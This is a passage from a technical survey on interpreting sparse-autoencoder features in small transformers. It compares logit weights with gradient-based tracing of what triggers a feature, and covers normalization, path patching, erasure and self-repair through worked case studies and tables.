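The researchers tested the approximation on a feature in the one-layer model that fires mainly on the token "'t", as in "doesn't". They ran the model on "The quick brown fox" followed by one of five words, added the traced-back direction to the stream before the MLP, and recorded the change in the feature's score. They also recomputed the gradient at each of the five words and compared it with the gradient at "doesn't". They did this comparison once with normalization *frozen* (treating the size of the stream as a constant) and once differentiating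 through both the normalization and the MLP.

| Last word | Score before | Rise after adding the direction | Cosine with "doesn't" gradient, frozen | Cosine, differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The direction raised the score every time, so it captures something about the feature. But the rise was more than twice as large for "dont" as for "testing", whereas it would be the same in every row if the MLP and its normalization were linear. The direction worked better, and the gradients agreed more closely, for words that already activated the feature more strongly.

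Dunefsky and Cohan saw a similar departure from linearity in a larger model. They scored prompts by how far the model favoured stereotypically female occupations over male ones, and the average was −2.9 for prompts with male names and 5.0 for prompts with female names. They then moved the male prompts along the direction they had traced back, by the amount that separated the two groups. In a linear model whose output depended only on that direction, this would have closed the gap in average score. Instead, it closed about 30% of the gap, and moving twice as far closed about 98%.

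In the two-layer model, the researchers tested a feature that fires on the apostrophe opening a value in a Python dictionary. They took 48 inputs spread across the range of the feature's scores and computed the gradient at each. The mean pairwise cosine similarity between gradients was 0.70 among the 24 highest-activating inputs, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. The researchers suggest that inputs which activate a feature lie in one region of activation space, where the MLP behaves similarly throughout.

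This encouraged them to average gradients over many strongly activating examples to get one direction per feature instead of one per prompt. At a mean cosine of 0.70, the average of the 24 gradients (scaled to equal length) would have a cosine of about 0.84 with a typical member. The average is therefore a respectable summary, but the ranking of tokens can still change considerably. When they compared the de-embedding from a single example with the one from an average over 100 examples, the two lists of top 200 tokens had 119 in common.

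They also checked the virtual weights by adding each earlier feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, one at a time, and measuring the change in the dictionary feature's score. The virtual weights predicted these changes very well on a prompt that strongly activates the feature, but failed to predict them on a prompt that doesn't.

These results raise doubts about one of the method's main attractions, its developers' hope that it will find activating inputs that a corpus search misses. They describe the method as largely independent of the input because it uses only the model's weights apart from the gradient. But the gradient is accurate near inputs that already activate the feature, and an unfamiliar input may be far from all of them. The method can still suggest good candidates, as the Hindi character shows, but it can't rule candidates out.

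### The problem of normalization

The model normalizes the stream before the MLP reads it, and the traced-back direction has to account for this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues recommend freezing normalization where possible, which means dividing by the stream's actual size on the prompt but treating that size as a fixed number. Their own tests give this advice mixed support.

There is a good mathematical argument for it. Doubling the whole stream doesn't change its normalized value, and so doesn't change the feature's score. If one differentiates through the normalization, the gradient must therefore be at right angles to the stream itself:

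$$\mathbf{n}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_0=0$$

In the one-layer model, $\mathbf{m}_0$ is little more than the current token's embedding plus what attention added. The attributions of all the parts must sum to zero, so the token that activated the feature can get a high score only if the rest of the stream gets an equally negative one. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes the same effect for a related technique. A gradient through the normalization assigns no effect to any change parallel to the stream. This does little harm for small changes but ruins the estimate for large ones. *RelP* (2025) calls the loss "relevance collapse" and avoids it by holding the normalization scale constant.

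Freezing the standard deviation also makes the components' contributions add up exactly to the value the model computed. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, treating the standard deviation as a constant makes normalization linear without changing the result.

Attributions can add up correctly without predicting what happens when a component is missing. To test whether direct score attribution predicts this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues set the token embedding or the attention output to zero, recorded how the feature's score changed, and correlated the changes with the attributions. They did this for all five features, on the 200 inputs that activated each feature most and on 200 spread evenly over its range of activation.

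| Feature | Agreement with zero-ablation | Better treatment of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket and quote in code | Strong on both sets of inputs | Little difference |
| "it is" after punctuation | Strong when differentiated, absent when frozen | Differentiated |
| "'t" | Good when differentiated | Differentiated, especially on the evenly spread inputs |
| "is" in theology and politics | Weaker, but still decent | Frozen, on the evenly spread inputs |
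| Dictionary value (two-layer model) | Decent on the top inputs, poor on the evenly spread ones | Frozen, by a little |

Attribution generally agreed better with ablation on the inputs that activated a feature most strongly, in line with the other tests. Each treatment of normalization gave better agreement for two features, and the two tied on the fifth. The clearest failure in the table came with the recommended treatment. For the "'t" feature, freezing made the gradients much more consistent from word to word but made attribution agree less well with ablation, so consistency between gradients is poor evidence that they are accurate.

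The "it is" feature is an even stronger reason not to judge a method by how sensible its output looks. Its direct-path de-embedding has "is" at the top if we ignore the normalization, but is mostly gibberish if we differentiate through the normalization. Yet the attributions that ignored the normalization had no relation to the ablation results.

A likely reason is that zero-ablation changes the size of the stream. In a toy model the token embedding is a large part of the stream, so removing it makes the stream much smaller, and normalization then scales up the rest. Attribution that freezes the normalization scale leaves out this rescaling by design, while attribution that differentiates through normalization includes it to a first approximation. The better choice may depend on whether the goal is to divide up the score the model computed or to predict the effect of an ablation.

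Larger models might have less trouble, since any one component is a smaller part of the stream. In three tasks, Dunefsky and Cohan found cosines of about 0.998 or more between directions computed with and without the normalization. They also proved that for a randomly chosen direction in $d$ dimensions, the expected angle between the two is less than $2\arccos\sqrt{1-1/(d-1)}$, which is about 5 degrees when $d=512$. The proof offers limited reassurance for SAE features, because the direction of a strongly firing feature is not random with respect to the stream and may well point partly along it.

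The error in size can also be large even when the change in direction is small. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared frozen direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 small with the head's true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalization. They measured the raw logit of the correct token, so part of the 49% may be a shift shared by all tokens, which would not affect the prediction. The result is still evidence against frozen calculations, both for a feature's inputs and for its logit weights, which also treat the final normalization as a constant.

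Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping activations. Earlier work had suggested that it would become more accurate without normalization, but Baroni and colleagues found no significant improvement. This suggests that much of its error comes from nonlinear parts of the model other than normalization, such as MLP neurons and the softmax inside attention.

Some newer methods change the gradient in those places too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the rules from *RelP*, which alter only the backward pass. For example, in MLP layers that multiply two vectors together, an ordinary gradient counts the product twice, once for each factor, so the rules halve the gradient.

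### Path patching as the slower alternative

*Path patching* addresses the same questions by intervening on the model. Dunefsky and Cohan describe it for a pair of inputs, one "clean" and one "dirty", that differ in the respect being studied. The method runs the model on both and stores every component's output. To measure the direct effect of component A on component B, it takes B's input from the clean run, replaces A's contribution with the one from the dirty run, and recomputes B's output. The change reaches B without passing through any other component. For longer paths, the method repeats the swap at each component in turn, then compares the final result with the clean run.

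Here B is the MLP layer and the result is the feature's score. Replacing the token embedding with that of each other token in the vocabulary, one at a time, would give a causal version of de-embedding that uses no gradient. The toy models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, few enough to run through a single small layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues argue that running every token through a large model would take too much compute.

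Nanda estimated that attribution patching, which uses gradients, is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible search would patch whole layers first and divide up only those that matter. Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same approximation to score every connection between components in a model's computational graph, again with three passes. They report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it did better than the slower automated methods available at the time.

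Where path patching and de-embedding disagree, path patching is more reliable, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge. When they de-embedded the dictionary feature, the token "VERY" ranked near the top of the list for the direct path. They then moved the MLP's input gradually from the apostrophe's embedding towards that of "VERY". The feature's score rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell. They explain that embeddings form a discrete set and the model never receives a vector halfway between two tokens, so the gradient at one token may reveal little about the feature's score at another. Nanda had expected gradient estimates to do badly at the embeddings for the same reason. This concern applies to de-embedding because its last step compares a gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary.

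A second disagreement was over how much attention matters to the "'t" feature. On one example, direct score attribution gave all tokens except the start-of-text marker a combined contribution of only 0.34, which suggested that attention hardly mattered. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with the output from a prompt on which the feature doesn't fire, the feature's activation changed by 1.12. They concluded that the linearization was misleading, possibly because it ignores nonlinear effects inside the MLP.

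This kind of mistake is harder to catch than the one about "VERY", because a token that wrongly appears at the top of a list is easy to test, while a component that wrongly gets a low score may go unnoticed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for attribution patching in *AtP*. Patching every component takes compute that grows with the number of components, so they propose using the gradient to choose which ones to patch for real. They also found two ways in which the plain gradient produces false negatives, changed the method to deal with both, and added an estimate of how many false negatives may remain, which MLP linearization lacks.

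Path patching is also limited because its result applies only to the chosen pair of inputs. A different dirty prompt might have given a figure other than 1.12. A traced-back direction averaged over many examples describes the feature in general, which is why its developers consider it useful despite the errors.

A conflict between a feature's logit weights and its reverse-engineered account therefore doesn't by itself discredit the logit weights. Both may be right, because they describe different things, or the gradient may be wrong. The easiest way to check a surprising token in a de-embedding list is to put it in a prompt and see whether the feature fires. Checking a head or layer with a surprisingly low score requires ablating it.

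## Five features on which the two readings were compared

Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues began each of their five case studies with the text on which the feature fires. They listed the tokens with the highest logit weights, then traced the feature back through the model. This gives two readings of each feature, and tests on actual prompts settle some of the disagreements between them.

### The models and the choice of features

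Four of the features come from GELU-1L and the fifth from GELU-2L, Nanda's toy transformers with one and two layers. Their training text was 80% web pages and 20% Python code. Each SAE has 16,384 features. The one for GELU-1L reconstructs the activations of the MLP neurons, and those for GELU-2L reconstruct the MLP layer's output. (Accounts of GELU-1L differ on the width of its MLP layer. The case studies give 1,024 neurons, but *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which describes SAEs of the same size for the same model, gives 2,048.)

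The researchers ran the models on 1,638,400 tokens of text and code, split into 12,800 prompts, to find text that activated the features. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire only once or twice in a corpus of that size.

They chose the features informally. Two were among the first in their dictionaries to fire often. Two others came from an audit that scored features against individual tokens, where a feature scored high if it fired on nearly every occurrence of one token and on little else. They picked the fifth largely at random. They reported every case study they began, so the set omits no failures.

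| Feature | Max-activating examples | Top logit weights | Mechanism found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "('" | "('" in code, mostly before "django" | "django", "utf" and other code tokens | Direct path for "('"; heads 0 and 3 read signs of code and lists; the Hindi character ह also raises the score | The weights agree with the examples but give no hint of the Hindi character |
| "it is" | "is" after "it", often with punctuation before | "advis", "advised", "conceivable", "recommended" | Direct path for "is"; head 0 reads "it" | The weights fit, and a reader could nearly guess the trigger |
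| "'t" | "'t" in words like "doesn't"; more weakly, "dont" and "didnt" | "s", punctuation with a closing quotation mark | Direct path for "'t" and negations; attention matters in some unknown way | The weights give no clue to the trigger |
| "is" in theology and politics | "is" and other forms of "to be" in such texts | "rael", "manifested", "violated", "aroused", "assertEquals" | Direct path for "is"; head 4 reads words like "soul" and "Divine" | The weights are hard to read, the mechanism is clear |
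| Python dictionary value (GELU-2L) | The apostrophe that opens a value, after "':" | "Male", "Female", mostly capitalized tokens | A first-layer head reads the "':" just before; the rest is only partly clear | The weights fit the context but don't identify the trigger |

### Features whose promoted tokens fit the context

Most of the top examples for the "('" feature have "django", the name of a Python web framework, as the next token. The model can't see that token when it computes the feature, so this suggests that the feature helps to predict it. But someone with only the logit weights would probably have described a feature for Django, or for web code in general, and would have had to guess that an opening bracket and quotation mark activate it.

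The researchers de-embedded the feature, which means they scored every input token by how much it should activate the feature. As they expected, "('" ranked first. The unrelated character ह also scored high, so they wondered whether their method had a bug and tested the character in a prompt. The feature's score did rise on ह, though less than on "('". They took this score before the SAE's bias and ReLU, so the test shows that ह pushes the feature towards firing, but not that it pushes hard enough to make the feature fire.

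Logit weights could not have revealed this second trigger, because a feature writes the same direction into the residual stream whatever made it fire, and only the amount varies. If the feature fires on Hindi text, it makes "django" slightly more likely there too. The researchers considered whether both tokens trigger the feature because their embeddings are similar, but other tokens have embeddings closer to that of "('" and don't trigger it. They left open whether the second trigger is useful to the model or a side effect of something else.

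Logit weights are most helpful for the "it is" feature. The tokens "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended" suggest an impersonal phrase such as "It is recommended that", and the feature does fire on "is" after "it". The mechanism is more specific than these tokens indicate, since they could also follow "it was" or "it would be". On the direct path, "is" ranks first and "are" second, but the prompt ". It are" gives the feature a score of only 0.151, compared with 1.903 for ". It is". Head 0 accounts for the "it", as the top three tokens in its de-embedding are all variants of that word.

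Head 1 appeared to contribute a little by responding to punctuation, but its top twenty tokens in the de-embedding are fragments such as "stitial" and "undes", and the full stop ranks 9,097th. The prompt "then it is" scores 1.390. Replacing "then" with "stitial" raises the score to 1.521, "undes" raises it to 1.626, and an ordinary comma raises it to 1.733. The de-embedding therefore correctly identified some odd fragments that raise the score, but it was a poor guide to which preceding tokens raise it most.

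For the Python dictionary feature, "Male" and "Female" are sensible predictions because an apostrophe after "':" opens a value, such as someone's gender. The same words could also follow a colon on a printed form or a comma in a spreadsheet, so they don't show that the apostrophe is the trigger. A reader could correctly and usefully infer that some kind of category or name comes next, but would have to guess which syntax triggers the feature.

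The mechanism found for this feature is also the least complete of the five. A head in the first layer attends to the "':" token, and its attention drops steeply if that token is more than one position back. This accounts well for the pattern in the examples. But on the direct path to the second MLP layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all gibberish and the apostrophe ranks 159th. Averaging the gradient over 100 examples raises it only to 87th.

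Tests of the unexpected tokens gave mixed results. Replacing the apostrophe with "corro" on the direct path alone raised the activation by 0.108. But "Î", which ranked first for the first-layer head, had no effect when the researchers put it before an apostrophe in a prompt. The path through both MLP layers was easier to interpret. Its top tokens include an equals sign with a quotation mark, which introduces a value in other notations, though the apostrophe itself still ranks only 102nd.

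The researchers also looked for first-layer features that feed into this one. They had hoped to find a handful but found 512 with weights more than two standard deviations from the mean, which they took as a sign of dense computation. If the 16,384 weights were normally distributed, though, about 370 would be that far above the mean, and about 750 would be that far from it in either direction. The count of 512 is therefore weak evidence of dense connections, because most of those weights could be noise around a few important ones. For this feature, the list of promoted tokens is easier to understand than the circuit.

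### The "'t" feature

The two readings differ most on the "'t" feature. The researchers looked at examples from across its whole activation range and found that it fires mainly on "'t" at the end of words such as "doesn't" and "won't". At lower activations it fires on misspellings such as "dont". Its highest logit weights are on "s" and on punctuation followed by a quotation mark. Someone who saw only these tokens might reasonably but wrongly call it a feature for the end of quoted speech.

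The tokens may still make sense as continuations. People often end a spoken sentence on a negative contraction ("No, I don't."), so a full stop and closing quotation mark are plausible next tokens after "'t". If the "s" is the bare letter, it could complete "dos and don'ts". Nobody has tested these guesses, and they are easier to think of once the trigger is known. It is hard to see how anyone would arrive at negation from the list alone.

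The list lacks the verbs that usually follow "don't", such as "know" or "want". One possible reason is that the embedding of "'t" and the attention heads, which also write to the residual stream, already make common verbs likely, so the feature only has to add what they leave out. In that case, even perfectly accurate logit weights would give an unrepresentative sample of what follows the trigger.

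De-embedding recovered the trigger. The top token on the direct path was "'t", and the other high-scoring tokens were "not", "Not" and misspelled contractions such as "wont".

The traced-back account wrongly made attention look unimportant to this feature, as the researchers found when they replaced the attention output. In a one-layer model, earlier words can affect a feature only through attention, so this feature seems to depend on more than the current token. The first part of the contraction is an obvious candidate. Because "'t" almost never appears without "don", "can", "won" or something similar before it, ordinary text can't show whether that part matters, but an artificial prompt with "'t" after an unrelated word could.

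### "Is" in theology and politics

This feature fires on "is" and occasionally on other forms of "to be", in passages about religion and politics. The researchers found no immediate interpretation for its logit weights. They suggested that "rael" might join with "is" to make "israel", and that "manifested" and "violated" sound somewhat biblical, but they couldn't explain "aroused" or "assertEquals", a function name from software testing.

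Some of these tokens have a simpler reading. "Manifested", "violated" and "aroused" are participles that can follow "is", as in "the spirit is manifested" or "anger is aroused". That would make "aroused" an unremarkable prediction for slightly old-fashioned prose, and leave "assertEquals" as the real oddity. However, this reading was easy to find only because the examples already contained the word "is". Without them, "rael" and "assertEquals" would have made any interpretation doubtful.

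The mechanism has two parts. The direct path responds most to "is", then to other forms of the verb, and head 0 adds to this by attending from "is" to itself. Head 4 supplies the context. In some prompts it responded to "spirit", to "Plato" and to the "ism" of "fundamentalism", and its top de-embedding tokens include "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death" and "Divine". The researchers suggest that this may be a common way to build features for a token in a certain context, with the direct path detecting the token and a few heads detecting related words nearby. None of the top tokens they list for head 4 is plainly political, so the evidence for the political half of the description comes mostly from the examples.

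### Why correct logit weights can still miss the trigger

All five features are in the last MLP layer of their model, so the mismatch can't come from later layers changing what a feature does, as it might in a deep model. In the last layer, the logit weights give a feature's full effect on the logits, up to normalization. This follows from the architecture, but the researchers didn't check it by removing features and measuring the logits.

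The mistake is to infer the trigger from the effect. For a feature in GELU-1L, the two depend on separate parts of the model and the SAE:

$$\text{trigger: }\ \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathbf{m})\qquad\qquad \text{effect: }\ W_U W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the normalized stream that enters the MLP layer, and $\sigma$ is the layer's GELU nonlinearity. No matrix appears on both sides. Replacing $\mathbf{d}_i$ with another feature's decoder direction would change all of feature $i$'s logit weights but not which tokens it fires on.

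*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, excluding features that rarely fire. The post's explanation is that the decoder direction has to represent the feature, while the encoder direction has to detect it without responding to overlapping features. Even with a cosine of 1, the tokens a feature promotes could still be unrelated to what activates it, because both directions are in neuron space and the model uses different matrices to map into and out of that space. For example, a single neuron can respond to negations and raise the logits of punctuation.

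The features left out of that median are an extreme case. About 60% of the dictionary, or nearly 10,000 features, fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of them have nearly the same encoder direction, and one passage activated 95% of them at once, but their decoder directions vary widely. A reader therefore can't infer what activates them from their logit weights. These features may be a by-product of training, since the SAE does almost as well without them, but they show that SAE training can produce features with similar triggers and different effects.

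Features in the last layer could instead be defined by the tokens they promote, which works fairly well for "('" and "it is" but badly for "'t". On this definition, the "('" feature raises "django" and similar tokens wherever the context supports them, and the bracket and quotation mark are just the most common such place in the corpus. The audit found that the "'t" feature fires on almost every occurrence of one token. If the tokens it promotes defined it, it should also fire in many other places, since a quotation can end after nearly any word, but it apparently doesn't.

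Promoted tokens tell us more about a feature's trigger when fewer contexts lead to them. Few phrases other than "it is" and its close variants lead to "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended" together, so that list is informative, whereas a great many phrases lead to a full stop and a closing quotation mark. Liu and Deng avoid inferring the trigger from promoted tokens by computing a separate list of input tokens for every feature. For features computed from MLP neurons, as in GELU-1L, computing that list also requires tracing the feature back through the MLP layer, which linearization makes possible.

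### Possible explanations for the odd tokens

Tokens such as "assertEquals" don't seem to fit as continuations either, so the difference between trigger and effect doesn't explain them. At least three other explanations are possible, but the researchers tested none of them.

Rare tokens may get high weights because training hardly penalizes them. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and a feature wrongly raises its logit by 3. Its probability becomes about 20 in a million, which adds roughly 0.00002 to the model's loss when some other token is correct. A mistake of the same size on a common word would increase the loss far more. One could test this explanation by counting how often the odd tokens occur in the training text and checking whether the top of the list makes more sense without the rarest tokens.

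The odd tokens may also be interference. The largest of 48,262 random draws from a normal distribution typically lies a little over four standard deviations above the mean, so a top token no further out than that needs no special explanation. The histogram of the feature's weights would show how far out the top token is. This check works whatever the length of the feature's decoder direction. Raw logit weights aren't comparable between the features described in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, because a bug in training left their decoder directions with unequal lengths.

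Finally, the SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction. Substituting its reconstruction for the MLP activations recovers 92% of the increase in loss caused by removing the layer, which is good but leaves room for errors in individual features. Also, if GELU-1L has 2,048 neurons and a stream of 512 entries, at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the stream, because the output matrix maps them to zero. The SAE still has to reconstruct activity in those dimensions, and a significant part of each encoder and decoder direction lies there. A feature could therefore have a clean trigger but be in the dictionary partly because it helps reconstruct activity that never reaches the logits. Training a second SAE on the same model would help check for errors. If "assertEquals" came up again for the matching feature, a random error in one SAE would be a less likely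 cause.

### How often the readings disagree

The five case studies show that logit weights can give no indication of what triggers a feature, even when they accurately describe its output, but the studies can't show how often this happens. If we count only "'t" as a clear mismatch and treat the five features as a random sample, one mismatch in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true rate.

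The sample wasn't random either. The audit selected for features that fire often, which excludes more than half of the GELU-1L dictionary if that dictionary resembles the SAE that *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes. It also favoured features that respond to a single token, and all five have a short, easily named trigger. A feature that responds to the general topic of a passage might behave differently. All five also come from the last MLP layer of very small models.

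*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analyzes how a larger sample of features, each responding to a single token, affects the logits, and reports a top-token match for 89% of them. This figure doesn't show that the "'t" feature is a rare exception, and it can't serve as an estimate of how often logit weights reveal the trigger of features like the five here, because many features in that sample may simply preserve the identity of the current token. Their decoder directions line up closely with the input embedding of the token that activates them most, with an average cosine of 0.674, compared with 0.392 for features that respond to several unrelated things. If a feature does preserve the current token's identity, its logit weights would reveal the trigger but would be a poor guide to the next word, since few words follow themselves, whereas the "'t" feature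 has the opposite problem.

A better estimate would need features drawn at random from a dictionary, with frequent and rare ones counted separately. A researcher would write down a guess at each feature's trigger from the logit weights alone, before seeing any examples, and then test the guess on new prompts. The guess has to come first because, as "'t" and "aroused" show, it is easy to find a reason for a promoted token once the trigger is known.

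## Whether the direct effect is the whole effect

The five features in the case studies are in the last MLP layer of their models, but most features that people interpret by their logit weights, such as Bloom and Lin's in GPT-2 small, are in earlier layers. Later attention heads and MLP layers can cancel what a feature writes, or respond to it by promoting tokens that the feature doesn't directly promote.

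### The total effect as a formula

As before, let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual stream where the SAE sits and $\mathbf{h}$ the final stream at the same position. When a feature's activation rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, $\mathbf{x}$ changes by $\varepsilon\mathbf{d}_i$ and the later layers respond. If we hold the scale of the final normalization fixed and fold its gains into $W_U$, the logits change by approximately

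$$\Delta\mathbf{z}\approx\varepsilon\,W_U\,J\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad J=\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}}{\partial\mathbf{x}}$$

Here $J$ is the *Jacobian* of the later layers, a square matrix of the rates at which each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ changes with each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. Every layer adds to the stream, so $\mathbf{h}$ is $\mathbf{x}$ plus whatever the later layers add. $J$ is therefore the identity matrix $I$ plus the Jacobian $R$ of those additions, and the total effect has two parts:

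$$\underbrace{W_U J\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{W_U R\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{through later layers}}$$

The logit weights describe the direct effect. Interpreting a feature by them amounts to replacing $J$ with the identity, which gives the right answer only if the later layers' responses don't affect the logits.

Suppose a feature adds 1 to token A's logit for each unit of activation. A later layer reads the feature, subtracts 0.8 from A's logit and adds 1.5 to token B's.

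| Effect per unit of activation | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (logit weights) | +1.0 | 0 |
| Through the later layer | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| Total | +0.2 | +1.5 |

Someone who saw only the logit weights would name the feature after A. They would expect one unit of activation to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of $e\approx 2.7$, but those odds actually fall by a factor of $e^{1.3}\approx 3.7$. If the first entry of the stream stands for A and the second for B, the matrix calculation is

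$$J\,\mathbf{d}_i=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Like MLP linearization, the formula is accurate only for small changes, and $J$ differs from prompt to prompt. A feature can also affect predictions at later positions, because attention heads there can read from the current position.

### Erasure

In the example, the later layer removes most of what the feature wrote on A. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components do this routinely, clearing directions that earlier components no longer need so that others can use the space. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer relative of the toy models in the case studies. To track how much of one vector $\mathbf{b}$ is present in another vector $\mathbf{a}$,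 they defined the *projection ratio*:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if $\mathbf{a}$ contains all of $\mathbf{b}$, 0 if it contains none, and negative if $\mathbf{a}$ points against $\mathbf{b}$.

They took $\mathbf{b}$ to be the output of one attention head in the first layer and $\mathbf{a}$ to be the residual stream at successive points, on 300 samples of training text. The median ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer partly cancelled the first-layer head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

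The six heads could have been writing against the first head's output by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether they were responding to it. They subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy from, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on what the first head wrote.

Direct logit attribution does not account for the erasure, and neither would logit weights. On 30 text samples, the researchers split the logit gap between the model's top two tokens into contributions from each component. The contributions of the first head and of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

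They then built four examples in which attribution is misleading. They picked tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the first head's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore) and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next token. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly predicted "bottom", and the head's direct attribution favoured it over "top". But that attribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 versions of unrelated text, while the attributions of other heads changed greatly under the same replacement.

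The head therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so the push can't be an inference from the cupboard. A constant push could still make "bottom" a little more likely everywhere, and this test alone doesn't rule that out. The projection ratios are the evidence that most of the push never reaches the output.

An SAE on the stream between the first and third layers would probably have one or more features for this head's output. Their logit weights would list "bottom" and "Church", which accurately describes the direct path, but later components would erase about nine-tenths of the effect. In the notation above, $R\,\mathbf{d}_i\approx-0.9\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The features could still affect components that read them before the erasure.

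Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, GELU-4L, but newer work suggests that their finding isn't limited to that model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and measured how much of an added direction survives to the end. A write before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction, while one in the last third of the model keeps up to eight-tenths. According to Oskin, the first two layers move information about the input token out of the directions that line up with tokens and store it elsewhere. Between these layers and the top, the stream mostly carries a write in its original coordinates, so erasure may be a smaller problem for features in the middle. Even when a direction is preserved, later layers can add effects of their own, as with token B in the example.

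Oskin also added up the contributions of all MLP neurons and attention channels to the logit of the predicted token. In the median of eighteen models, the contributions against the token totaled seven times the net sum. Because of this cancellation, a component that clearly promotes a token on its own may explain little of why the model predicts it. The cancellation isn't necessarily erasure, since it doesn't require one component to react to another.

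### Self-repair

Later layers can also make up for a missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer as a result, so the removal did less damage than the removed layer's direct effect would suggest. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less after an ablation.

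Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary text instead of a single task, removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair throughout, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms. Removing a head changes the size of the final stream and therefore its normalization, which can restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect. Small groups of neurons that normally erase part of the head's output also erase less when the head is absent.

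The second mechanism is erasure, which can look like repair when a component is removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.6. Removing the head also removes the neurons' response, so the logit falls by only 0.4. Someone who expected a fall of 1.0 would conclude that the model had repaired 60% of the damage, even though no component did anything new. A backup attention layer, by contrast, makes a contribution that was absent from the intact model.

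A small change after ablation doesn't prove that the logit weights misdescribe the direct path. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier and removed whole layers or heads, each of which writes in many directions, so they don't show how much self-repair to expect after ablating one SAE feature.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that later layers can produce an effect that is absent from the direct path. The researchers took vectors that represent concepts and separated out the part made of directions that dispose the model to say particular words. When they swapped one concept for another using only the remaining part, the new concept entered the model's top five answers on 5% of trials. This fell to zero when they also stopped later layers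 from changing the word-related directions. The remaining part's small effect had come entirely from later layers translating it into those directions, which is indirect action rather than self-repair.

### Effects through the final normalization

A component can also change the prediction without promoting any particular token. The final logits are $W_U G\,\mathbf{h}/s(\mathbf{h})$, where $s(\mathbf{h})$ is the size of the stream. If a neuron writes in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, the numerator barely changes but $s(\mathbf{h})$ grows, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and the neuron increases $s(\mathbf{h})$ by a quarter. The logits become 3.2 and 1.6, and the odds between the tokens fall from 7.4 to about 5, so the model is less confident even though the ranking is unchanged.

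Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have large output weights but barely align with the unembedding, so judged by their top tokens, they would seem to do almost nothing. To measure normalization's role, they changed the neurons' activations first with the normalization scale free to respond, then with it fixed. Most of the effect depended on the scale.

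The confidence neurons became inactive in the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without normalization. This fits the explanation well, although the evidence comes from the same family of older models.

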